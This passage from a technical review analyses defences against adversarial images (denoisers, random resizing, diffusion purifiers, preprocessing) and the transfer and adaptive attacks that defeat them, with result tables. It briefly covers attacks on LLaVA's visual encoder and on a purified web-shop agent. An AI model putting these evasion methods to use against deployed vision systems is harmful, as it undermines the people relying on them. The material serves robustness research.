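Liao and colleagues therefore replaced the pixel difference with a difference in the classifier's response:

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier. One version uses the last convolutional layer, and another uses the logits. As with the luring network, training changes only the front component and needs no labels. But the luring loss trains P to change how the classifier ranks the wrong classes, while this loss trains D to preserve the classifier's response to the clean picture.

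D is a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in several stages to capture its broad structure and then enlarges it again. Connections between stages of the same resolution carry fine detail across. D outputs an estimate of the noise with its sign reversed, and adding this to the attacked image gives the cleaned image.

To make training data, Liao and colleagues attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet pictures in seven ways, which gave 210,000 attacked images. They computed all seven attacks on classifiers without D in front. Four attacks used single-step FGSM, one on each of three classifiers and one on all three together. The other three used FGSM repeated for two, four and eight steps on all three together. Budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255.

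The same is true of the test images. The "white-box" test set contains FGSM examples made on the bare Inception v3 and four-step examples made on Inception v3 and the other two training classifiers together, so it measures transfer from bare models to a model with the denoiser in front. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" is the right word for these attacks, since the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser. For the black-box set, they ran the same two attacks on Inception v4. The table shows accuracy on all test images, including those that Inception v3 misclassifies without an attack.

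| Defence | Clean | White-box set, 4/255 | White-box set, 16/255 | Black-box set, 4/255 | Black-box set, 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3, no denoiser | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

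With the denoiser trained on logits, the white-box examples at 4/255 lower T's accuracy by only one percentage point. The denoiser also does better than adversarial training in every column for adversarial examples, but this test included no direct attacks on either defence.

The guided denoiser removes part of the perturbation and adds a pattern of its own that moves the classifier back towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues found that its output differs more from the clean image than the attacked image does. The patterns it adds transfer between classifiers, much as adversarial perturbations do. On the black-box set at 16/255, a ResNet's accuracy was 48.6% alone, 72.7% behind the denoiser trained with Inception v3, and 74.6% behind a denoiser trained with that ResNet.

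Their contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained on a larger set of attacks, and averaged the logits. It scored 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 92.4%. Two of the four classifiers were adversarially trained, and averaging also helps, so the score does not measure the effect of the denoisers alone.

### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up needed no training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge each image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then place it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels a side. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. Depending on its architecture, the unchanged classifier still correctly classifies between 97.3% and 99.3% of the clean images it got right on its own.

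The contest entry used an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image, some of them mirrored. That classifier scored 77.3% without the random resizing and 92.4% with it. Sharma and colleagues note that most attackers would attack this classifier directly, since its parameters were public. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from attacks on M that failed to transfer to T.

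Xie and colleagues also tested three attackers of their own. The first attacked the bare classifier. The second knew about the defence and attacked the classifier behind one fixed version of the resizing and padding, and the third attacked it behind 21 versions at once. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 behind the random component. The DeepFool and C&W attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

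| Attack | Made on the bare classifier | Made with one fixed version | Made with 21 versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

A tiny change of scale could undo the last two attacks. In another test, C&W examples reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 2.6% on images 330 pixels wide. When Xie and colleagues enlarged the same examples to 331 pixels, accuracy rose to 97.8%.

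They explain this by saying that attacks with many steps tend to overfit the surrogate. But DeepFool and C&W also look for small perturbations, so they stop close to M's decision boundary, and almost any disturbance may then push the example back across it. FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget, and many more of its examples got past the defence, although it was much weaker on the bare classifier. The study didn't test an attack that both takes many steps and uses the whole budget, such as PGD or MIM, so the accuracies above 95% are little evidence of how well the defence would work against one.

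In the last column, an attack that considered only 21 of the 12,528 versions reduced accuracy under C&W from about 97% to 63%. Xie and colleagues regarded attacking every version as computationally impossible, but this result shows that an attacker does not need to consider them all.

### Attacks through the whole pipeline

Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) against the random resizing. Averaging gradients over random draws works because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients:

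∇ₓ E[J_M(P(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ J_M(P(x), y)]

where E is the average over random draws of P. With a budget of about 8/255, EOT reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. They attacked the random resizing on its own, without the adversarially trained classifier of the contest entry.

Liao and colleagues reported 75.2% accuracy for the guided denoiser, a neural network denoiser, on their white-box test set at a budget of 4/255. Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget with plain PGD. Their targeted attacks also produced the chosen label every time.

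Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. In the test by Liao and colleagues, T passes if it correctly classifies x + δ_M, where δ_M is a perturbation chosen to fool M. In the test by Athalye and Carlini, T passes only if PGD finds no perturbation that fools T within the budget. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, so an attacker has many perturbations besides δ_M to choose from. The averaging component in the two-pixel example fails in the same way.

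The denoiser's training makes such a gap likely. D was trained on seven attacked versions of each picture, all made on bare classifiers before training began. It learned to undo patterns of that kind, but nothing in the loss controls what it does with others. PGD on T follows the gradient through D, so it can search for changes that D fails to remove or even enlarges. M is no more robust than before, and a small change by D to the picture can greatly change M's response. This helps D repair attacked images, but an attacker may also be able to exploit it. Adversarial training avoids part of this problem by making new attacks on the current model throughout training. Liao and colleagues mention a similar scheme, in which a second network generates the attacks, as future work.

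Athalye and Carlini also disagree with Liao and colleagues about which test matters. Liao and colleagues argue that attackers seldom have full access to a real system, so defences against black-box attacks are more useful. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know what kind it is and lack only its parameters. Attackers in the contest had to submit their programs without seeing the denoiser, so the denoiser's score could not settle this disagreement.

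A follow-up contest in 2018, CAAD, provided better evidence because the first contest's organisers had required teams to publish their code. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, tested the two 2017 defences with the new budget of 32/255. MIM on eight surrogate classifiers fooled the denoiser entry 69.9% of the time and the random resizing entry 71.5% of the time. A network trained in advance to turn ordinary pictures into adversarial ones fooled them 100% and 99.9% of the time. Neither attack used the denoiser's gradients. However, the budget was twice the old maximum, and two of the four classifiers behind the denoisers were among the eight surrogates. The denoiser can therefore fail against transferred examples too, but these results don't show that it would do so at 4/255.

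### The same component in front of the surrogate

Xie and several of his co-authors then used their own defence as an attack. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they put random resizing and padding in front of the surrogate. Later work calls the method DIM. At step t, the attacker draws a component Pₜ, which resizes and pads the image with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. Combined with momentum, the update is

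gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ_M(Pₜ(xᵗ), y) / ‖∇ₓJ_M(Pₜ(xᵗ), y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

When p = 0, the attack is MIM. When p is above 0, the surrogate is an augmented model M∘Pₜ that changes from step to step, and the attacker hopes the finished example will transfer to a classifier with no component in front of it or with a different one.

Averaging gradients over several random draws might help the attack by shrinking the part of the gradient that is specific to each draw. The gradient for one draw can be written as s + r, where s is the average over all possible draws and r is specific to that draw. The average of n independent draws is then s plus a remainder about 1/√n times the size of a typical r. As n grows, the attack follows s more closely, and s is the direction that raises the average loss over all the random versions.

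Suppose the gradient on the bare surrogate is a pattern of stripes one pixel wide that alternately lighten and darken the picture. If padding shifts the picture by one pixel, the gradient reverses at every pixel, and averaging the two gradients cancels them. If the stripes are ten pixels wide, the same shift leaves the direction of the change the same at 90% of the pixels. Averaging over shifts therefore favours broader patterns, which are also more likely to survive a blur, a change of scale or JPEG compression. The example may still fail against a component that removes broad patterns, or one unlike anything the attacker sampled.

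DIM takes only one draw per step, and momentum helps average the gradients across steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021) instead averages the gradients of several draws within each step, because a single draw can push the image in an unhelpful direction.

Xie and colleagues measured the gain on 5,000 images that all the tested classifiers got right, with a budget of 15/255 and p = 0.5. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, random resizing raised the success rate of repeated FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5% and that of MIM from 36.6% to 63.9%. Both attacks, with or without resizing, fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time. Transfer to an adversarially trained Inception v3 remained poor, rising from 8.9% to 14.3% for MIM. A higher p generally improved transfer further but lowered success on the surrogates.

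They also attacked the top three defences from the 2017 contest, using eight classifiers as surrogates and budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The third-place defence applied JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

| Attack | Guided denoiser (1st) | Random resizing (2nd) | JPEG, rotation, shifting, zooming (3rd) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| MIM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
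| DIM without momentum | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| DIM with momentum | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

In the paper's headline result, average attack success rises from 66.4% with MIM to 73.0% with DIM and momentum. That average includes three bare classifiers that were also surrogates, on which MIM already succeeded at least 95% of the time. On the three contest defences alone, the average rises from 35.7% to 51.4%, so the headline figures understate the gain on models the attack has to transfer to.

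The largest gain over MIM, 24 percentage points, came against random resizing, which the attack copies. Part of that gain may therefore come from guessing P correctly. But success also rose by 18 points against the third-place defence, most of whose steps differ from those in the attack. Attacks succeeded least often against the denoiser, and momentum slightly reduced their success against it.

Targeted attacks benefited far more from random resizing. At 32/255, Sharma and colleagues ran MIM for 1,000 steps on a group of classifiers and tested the examples on NASNet, an undefended classifier outside the group. NASNet gave the attacker's chosen label 0.5% of the time. Random resizing at every step raised this to 71.5%, and raised the success rate against the guided denoiser from 0% to 68.9%. But after only ten steps, the method succeeded less than 1% of the time against either model, so it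 was useless under the contest's time limit.

Sharma and colleagues found a quicker method, which was to blur the gradient before each step. With ten steps, this raised the success rate of targeted attacks against the denoiser from 0% to 62.9%. They write that the effect is not well understood, but the chain rule suggests a reason. A symmetric blur in front of M also blurs the gradient, so blurring M's gradient approximates an attack on M with a blur in front of it. The denoiser was trained on attacks against bare classifiers and may have been much worse at removing the smoother patterns that blurring produces.

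### Richer transformations against newer defences

Later attacks keep the structure of DIM but use more varied transformations and more of them per step. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, call the surrogates M∘P₁, M∘P₂ and so on an "implicit ensemble", because they share M's parameters and differ only in the transformation. If two transformations produce nearly the same response in M's early layers, their gradients will be largely redundant, even if the transformed images look different.

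Their attack, FRO, therefore combines a local and a global change. It cuts the image into blocks, randomly stretches some and shrinks others, then tilts the whole image as if seen at an angle. At each of ten steps, it averages the gradients of 21 randomly changed versions and adds momentum. By the estimate above, averaging 21 independent draws leaves a remainder about 22% the size of a typical r. More versions generally help every attack of this type, so Liu and colleagues also used 21 versions for each of the five attacks they compared with FRO.

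The defence tests used a single Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. NRP is a network trained to purify images.

| Target | Success of FRO | Success of the five other attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guided denoiser | 92.3% | 79.3–89.4% |
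| NRP in front of ResNet-18 | 81.7% | 74.9–79.2% |
| DiffPure | 47.6% | 28.6–45.9% |
| NRP in front of a vision transformer | 41.4% | 29.9–34.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 35.8% | 27.4–36.0% |

The guided denoiser offers hardly any protection here. FRO's success rate against it falls within the range for five undefended convolutional classifiers, 87.6% to 96.4%. DIM's earlier 20.0% is not directly comparable, because that test mixed smaller perturbation budgets and used the four-classifier contest entry. But FRO used one surrogate instead of eight, and all six attacks succeeded at least 79% of the time without any gradient from the denoiser.

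Liu and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 and the vision transformer without NRP, so its effect can be measured separately. FRO fooled the bare ResNet-18 94.4% of the time and the bare transformer 61.0%. Adding NRP lowered success by about 13 percentage points on ResNet-18 and about 20 on the transformer, to 41.4%. Most of the transformer's resistance comes from its difference from the surrogate, which the 41.4% alone would not show.

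DiffPure and randomised smoothing held up better, but the table does not show how much of that is due to the component in front, because the classifiers behind them also differ. A test that separates the two effects would need the same classifier behind every purifier, and preferably a perturbation budget too small to degrade the picture.

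## Filters and diffusion purifiers in front of one classifier

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as M, put eight purifiers in front of it one at a time, and attacked 500 images with a budget of 4/255. Three of the purifiers are ordinary image operations, and the other five use diffusion models.

### What the purifiers do to a perturbation

The mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 5 × 5 square around it. If a perturbation raises and lowers alternate columns by 4/255, every square contains three columns of one kind and two of the other, so the filter shrinks the change to 0.8/255. It shrinks a checkerboard pattern with the same 4/255 changes to 0.16/255. But a uniform change of 4/255 across a patch much wider than five pixels passes through in full, except near the patch's edges.

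The Gaussian purifier adds a little random noise, then averages pixels, giving nearer ones more weight. JPEG compression describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 40, a strength of 15 becomes 0 and a strength of 25 becomes 40, so JPEG can enlarge a change as well as erase it. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, where most attacks on a bare classifier make their changes.

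DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, is the basic diffusion purifier. It first adds noise to the attacked image xₐ:

x(t\*) = √(1 − v) · xₐ + √v · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and v sets how much of the result is noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier receives the denoised image. The parameter t\* determines v. Wang and colleagues use t\* = 0.15, or 150 of the model's 1,000 noise steps. With the usual noise schedule, v is about 0.21, and the noise at a typical pixel is about 17 times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make there.

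Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular image gets its correct label back. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound limits the damage from purifying, but because it is never smaller than the perturbation and grows with the amount of noise, it doesn't show that purifying removes the perturbation.

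Too much noise also erases what the picture shows. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes this trade-off, and its purifier, DCDefense, handles it by using a network's attention maps to add different amounts of noise to different regions. SSNI varies the amount of noise by image. MimicDiffusion and ContrastDiff instead steer the denoising.

### Attacking through a shorter purifier

To run PGD on T, an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this growth with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation in a fixed amount of memory. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was 67.8% on clean images and 40.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

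The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced it with the gradient of a shorter purifier. The shorter purifier uses DDIM to remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can store them all and compute the gradient directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy against PGD with the adjoint gradient, 46.8% against PGD with the shorter purifier's gradient, and 81.5% against BPDA, which ignores the purifier's own gradient.

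Lee and Kim used the shorter purifier to attack the longer one it imitates. Wang and colleagues test the resulting examples on other purifiers too, and on M alone. Their DDIM purifier adds 150 steps' worth of noise and removes it in three steps. The attack repeats the following 40 times:

1. Run the current image through the DDIM purifier five times, with fresh noise each time, and give each result to ResNet-50.
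2. Average the five losses and compute the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the average loss, keeping the total change within the budget.

The attacker keeps the version with the highest average loss. An image takes 2.3 minutes, and the attack never uses the target purifier.

Averaging over several random runs per step makes the examples much more effective. They fooled ResNet-50 behind DiffPure 49.0% of the time with one run per step and 63.6% with five. Ten runs raised this only to 67.4% and took 21.4 minutes per image, because they did not fit in memory at once.

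### Transfer in both directions

The table shows ResNet-50's error rate behind each purifier on clean images, PGD examples made on ResNet-50 alone, and examples made through DDIM.

| Component P | Clean images | Made on bare M | Made through DDIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
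| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of the eight purifiers | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

The published averages for the two attacks are 25.7% and 80.4%. Both include the row with no purifier, which raises the first average considerably because PGD always fools the model it was made on. Over the eight purifiers alone, PGD made on bare M averages 16.5%.

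Even 16.5% probably overstates the transfer, because it appears to include images that the pipeline already got wrong without an attack. If all the columns use the same 500 images, ResNet-50 behind DiffPure was wrong on 24 clean images and 30 attacked ones, so the attack added six errors. Across the eight purifiers, the attack raised the error rate by about nine percentage points on average, and most of that increase came from the mean filter, the Gaussian purifier and MimicDiffusion.

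Clean errors matter much less for the examples made through DDIM. They account for at most 4.8 of the 63.6 points behind DiffPure, and there are none without a purifier. A targeted test at 16/255 also supports this, because a clean error would rarely match the attacker's chosen label. Examples made through DDIM produced that label 93.0% of the time on bare M and 66.0% of the time behind DiffPure, while examples made on bare M never produced it behind DiffPure.

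A purifier can therefore stop almost every attack made on bare M and still fail against one made through a different purifier. The two purifiers don't need to be closely matched, since examples made through DDIM also get past the mean filter and JPEG. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing M doesn't make transfer inevitable, and the low figures for examples made on bare M support this. But the figures don't show how well the attack would work with a different classifier behind the private purifier.

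The low transfer from bare M may not extend to other tasks either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) placed SSNI in front of an AI agent that carries out tasks such as using web-shop pages. With SSNI in place, the agent was right on 90.5% of clean inputs but only 56.7% of 60 attacked ones, even though the attacker did not know about the defence.

Examples made through DDIM also fooled DiffPure more often than the direct attack in DiffPure's original evaluation. That attack, AutoAttack, made DiffPure fail on about 40% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The transferred examples did so on at least 62%, with the same budget and classifier architecture. The two studies used different pictures, but a transferred attack outperforming a direct one is the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues describe. The original 40.9% accuracy under attack therefore probably reflects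 a poor gradient, as Lee and Kim's results also suggest.

Papers on newer purifiers still report high accuracy under attacks designed for these purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD through the whole pipeline, with perturbations of up to 8/255. That attack took 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient. Lee and Kim's results show how much a better approximation can change such a figure.

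The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues roughly explains how a perturbation can survive noise 17 times its size. The perturbation shifts the model's total in proportion to n, the number of pixel values, while random noise partly cancels out and shifts it only in proportion to √n. With 150,000 values, this noise would shift the total only about 1/23 as much as the perturbation. In this model, noise alone therefore cannot mask the perturbation, so purification depends on the denoiser removing it. PGD through DDIM searches for patterns that a denoiser leaves in place.

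### How the surrogate's purifier matters

Wang and colleagues also made adversarial examples through the mean filter and the Gaussian purifier. The columns below show the component in front of the surrogate, and the rows show the component in front of the target.

| Target's P | None | Mean filter | Gaussian | DDIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0% | 51.4% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
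| JPEG | 19.4% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

The mean filter allows an exact comparison of the two directions, because M and P stay the same and only the source and target swap. Transfer succeeds 31.4% of the time from M to M∘P and 51.4% of the time from M∘P to M. Up to 13 points of the 31.4% are clean errors. A blur would be expected to produce this asymmetry, because it removes fine patterns but keeps broad ones. The asymmetry can't be explained by one model being harder to fool, since direct attacks on either model always succeed.

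Attacks through the mean filter are nearly useless against DiffPure, which fails on 7.4% of the attacked images and 4.8% of the clean ones. Planning for a purifier is therefore not enough if that purifier is much weaker than the target's.

DDIM examples fool bare M more often than mean-filter examples do, even though the mean filter changes a picture less than a diffusion purifier does and so might be expected to give gradients closer to M's own. One possible explanation is that the mean filter gives M a blurred picture, on which M behaves unusually, while DDIM gives it something closer to an ordinary photograph. Results with different numbers of denoising steps offer some support. A single step tends to produce a blurry picture, and examples made through a one-step DDIM fooled bare M 67.4% of the time. With five steps, the rate rose to 91.0%, while success against DiffPure rose only from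 57.6% to 64.0%. Measuring the cosine between M's gradients on the original and purified pictures would test this explanation directly.

### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues explain the asymmetry differently, using what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. These maps label each colour value of each pixel according to how the purifier responds there. They make one as follows:

1. Purify a clean picture ten times and average the results.
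2. Raise or lower every value of the picture by 16/255 at random, purify it ten more times, and record how the average output changes. Do this for five random patterns.
3. Label a location 0 if its output never changes by more than 2/255. Label it −1 if the output always changes by more than that and always in the same direction, even though the input there moved both ways. Label it +1 in all other cases.

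They treat only the +1 locations as useful to an attacker. They compare two purifiers by averaging the cosine similarity between the purifiers' maps over 100 pictures. Every pair had a positive similarity, and the stronger purifiers had fewer +1 locations.

On their account, an attack through a weak purifier puts part of its perturbation in locations that a stronger purifier suppresses. An attack through DDIM has fewer usable locations, and weaker purifiers tend to leave those usable too. This would explain why examples transfer well from DDIM to the mean filter but badly from the mean filter to DiffPure. The similarity scores do not explain this asymmetry, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

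For ordinary classifiers, the maps are made from M's gradient instead, and each location is labelled with the gradient's sign, or 0 if the gradient is close to zero. Similarity was near zero between standard classifiers and positive between adversarially trained ones, and normalised transfer rates followed the same pattern. However, the OPS attack transferred 14.3% of the time from the standard ResNet-50 to other standard classifiers, so low similarity does not rule out transfer.

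The purifier maps are weaker evidence because they leave out M, which may ignore a pixel where the purifier's output varies. The maps also have only one label per location, but a purifier may treat different patterns at the same location differently. The mean filter does this, letting a wide patch through but almost erasing stripes that cover the same pixels.

The definition causes another problem with the mean filter. Averaging 25 random changes of 16/255 leaves a change larger than 2/255 about 42% of the time. Over five random patterns, about 94% of locations therefore get the label +1, and which locations get it depends on chance rather than on the picture. The cosine between this map and another purifier's map then mainly measures whether the other map has more +1s than −1s, so it can be clearly positive even if the two purifiers share no particular weak spots. Shuffling the locations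 in one map and recomputing the cosine would show how much of each similarity comes from the label counts alone.

So far, there is clearer evidence that similar maps accompany transfer than that they explain it. An experiment could allow changes only at locations that two purifiers both label +1, then allow the same number of changes elsewhere, and compare the transfer rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that future defences should make their maps less alike. If this also reduced transfer between equally strong purifiers, it would be much better evidence that shared sensitivity causes transfer.

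### Swapping the visual encoder, and robust classifiers

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its visual encoder turns a picture into features, which a small network passes on to the language model. They changed only the encoder, choosing between the standard CLIP and three adversarially trained ones called FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. As in the earlier test, everything behind the front part stayed the same, although the encoder, unlike a purifier, outputs features instead of a picture.

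At 4/255, examples made with CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Transfer between robust encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while direct attacks on the same systems succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time. Transfer between FARE and SimCLIP reached about 90% of the direct rate, compared with about half for pairs that included TeCoA. FARE and SimCLIP both come from unsupervised adversarial training, so similar training methods may matter more for transfer than robustness in general.

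With a budget of 16/255, examples made with robust encoders fooled the CLIP system 28.2% to 31.0% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a direct attack. Examples made with CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders less than 1% of the time. Sharing the language model is therefore not enough for an attack to transfer.

Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between classifiers that share only an architecture. At 4/255, PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the adversarially trained model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. Direct attacks succeeded 100% of the time on the standard classifier and 32.2% on the robust one. None of the other six attacks exceeded 2.2% from standard to robust or 6.4% from robust to standard. Adversarial training changes parameters throughout the classifier, while a purifier leaves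 M unchanged, so an attack that gets past the purifier can still exploit all of M's original weaknesses.

### The EfficientNetB0 study

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, September 2026) appears to contradict the finding that simple filters stop many examples made on the bare classifier. The paper tests whether blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing, reducing the number of colour levels, or blurring followed by JPEG can undo FGSM examples made on three classifiers. Two of the classifiers, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, are small networks for phones and cameras. They filter each channel of an image separately before mixing the channels.

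At the smallest perturbation budget Mukta and colleagues tested, the best filter restored the correct label for 52.2% of successful adversarial examples on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. They conclude that filters fail on small networks of this type and could only do worse against a stronger attack than FGSM.

Contrary to that last claim, strength against M does not imply strength against M∘P. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images and photographed them, which in effect placed a printer and a camera in front of the classifier. Among examples with a perturbation size of 16/255 that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, photographing restored the correct label for 5.1% of those made with FGSM and 60.0% of those made with repeated steps. Blurring, noise and JPEG compression could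 undo 80% to 90% of the repeated-step examples. An attack that is stronger on the bare classifier can therefore be easier for a filter to undo.

This helps explain why filters look worse in the September study than in the July one. Even on ResNet50, 71% of the successful FGSM examples in the September study still fooled the classifier after the strongest blur, whereas Wang and colleagues found errors on 32.8% of PGD examples behind their Gaussian purifier. But the difference in budget should make filters look better in the September study, where the smallest budget is below 1/255. Kurakin and colleagues found that photographing the images restored 49.5% of FGSM examples at 2/255, far more than at 16/255. The filter settings differ as well, so the choice of attack may not account for the whole gap.

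The budgets are also hard to compare within the September study. Mukta and colleagues report the same pixel difference for ResNet50 at ε = 0.05 as for MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.1, which suggests that the same ε changed the images twice as much for ResNet50. They report that FGSM examples transferred between these two classifiers 100% of the time at every budget, although FGSM fooled ResNet50 itself only 94.2% of the time at the smallest budget.

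Their proposal to use the filters for detection has a separate problem. They argue that filtering changes the classifier's answers on many clean pictures but hardly ever on adversarial ones. They measured only how often the classifier returned the correct label, so they would have missed a change from one wrong label to another. If adversarial answers did stay the same, their detector would flag clean pictures more often than adversarial ones, because it raises an alarm when filtering changes the output a lot.

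The EfficientNetB0 result may come from a mistake in preparing the images. Mukta and colleagues say they scaled all inputs from −1 to 1, but the version of EfficientNetB0 in Keras, the software library they used, takes values from 0 to 255 and rescales them internally. The measured difference between clean and attacked images was the same at every budget and equivalent to about 59% of the full pixel range, which a small perturbation cannot produce. Mukta and colleagues attribute this difference to the classifier's internal scaling and leave it out of their comparison of image quality, but they keep the recovery rates.

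If the attacked images reached EfficientNetB0 on the wrong scale, it would misclassify nearly all of them at any perturbation budget and behind any filter, which matches the results. Running the attack code with ε set to zero would test this. If EfficientNetB0 still misclassified the images, the scaling would be at fault, and the experiment would not show whether filters protect this kind of network.

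## Resizing, cropping and compression in image prediction services

Few prediction services use a purifier, but most crop, resize or compress a picture before classifying it. *Preprocessors Matter!*, by Sitawarin and colleagues, measures how much these steps hinder an attacker who can send pictures to a service and sees only the top label. This attacker queries T directly, so the study measures how hard T is to fool, not how many examples made on M still work on T.

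### Many pictures, one model input

All of these steps turn many different pictures into the same model input, a property called invariance. A centre crop ignores the border. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block, so shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 keeps 4.8% of the pixels. Quantisation rounds each value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale, and every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102. JPEG rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the picture.

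Suppose P keeps the central 4 × 4 pixels of a 6 × 6 picture. The 20 border pixels have no effect on T, so an attacker who tests one pixel per query learns nothing from 20 of the 36 queries. An attacker who changes every pixel at once learns something from each query, but the changes to the border are useless. If each pixel changes by 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √36 = 0.6, but the part that reaches M has a size of only 0.1 × √16 = 0.4. An attacker who knows about the crop can leave the border unchanged and get the same result with a perturbation of size 0.4.

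Label-only attacks mostly work in the second way. HopSkipJump (HSJA) adds random noise to the picture many times and estimates a gradient by averaging the noise patterns according to the labels they produce. Noise in pixels that P discards never affects the label, so the average there is meaningless, but the attack adds it to the picture anyway. Rounding can also waste whole queries, because noise too weak to push any value past a rounding threshold leaves M's input unchanged.

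### What the unaware attacker loses

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues ran four label-only attacks on 1,000 test pictures, usually with 5,000 queries per picture, and recorded the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation each attack needed. They tried several settings for each attack and reported the best, without counting the queries an attacker would need for this tuning.

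They then gave the attacker knowledge of P. For cropping and resizing, the attack bypasses P:

1. Crop or shrink the picture to the size that M uses.
2. Run an ordinary attack on the small picture. The service has no reason to crop or resize it again, so the queries in effect reach M directly.
3. Find the smallest change to the original picture that P turns into the small adversarial one.

Resizing is a linear operation, x_m = Ax, so the last step has an exact solution, δ = A⁺(x′_m − x_m), where x′_m is the adversarial picture at the smaller size and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which gives the smallest change that works. Quantisation and JPEG involve rounding, which can't be bypassed this way. For these, the attacker sends pictures that have already been through P, estimates M's gradient from the answers, and uses the chain rule to carry it back through a smooth approximation of P.

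The table gives the results for untargeted HSJA, which needed 3.6 on the bare classifier. The aware column uses the better of the two attacks where both apply. The last column gives the share of the increase over 3.6 that knowing P removes.

| Component P | Unaware attack | Aware attack | Loss recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 100% |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.6 | 100% |
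| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 91% |
| Quantisation, 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 79% |
| Quantisation, 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | Over 100% |
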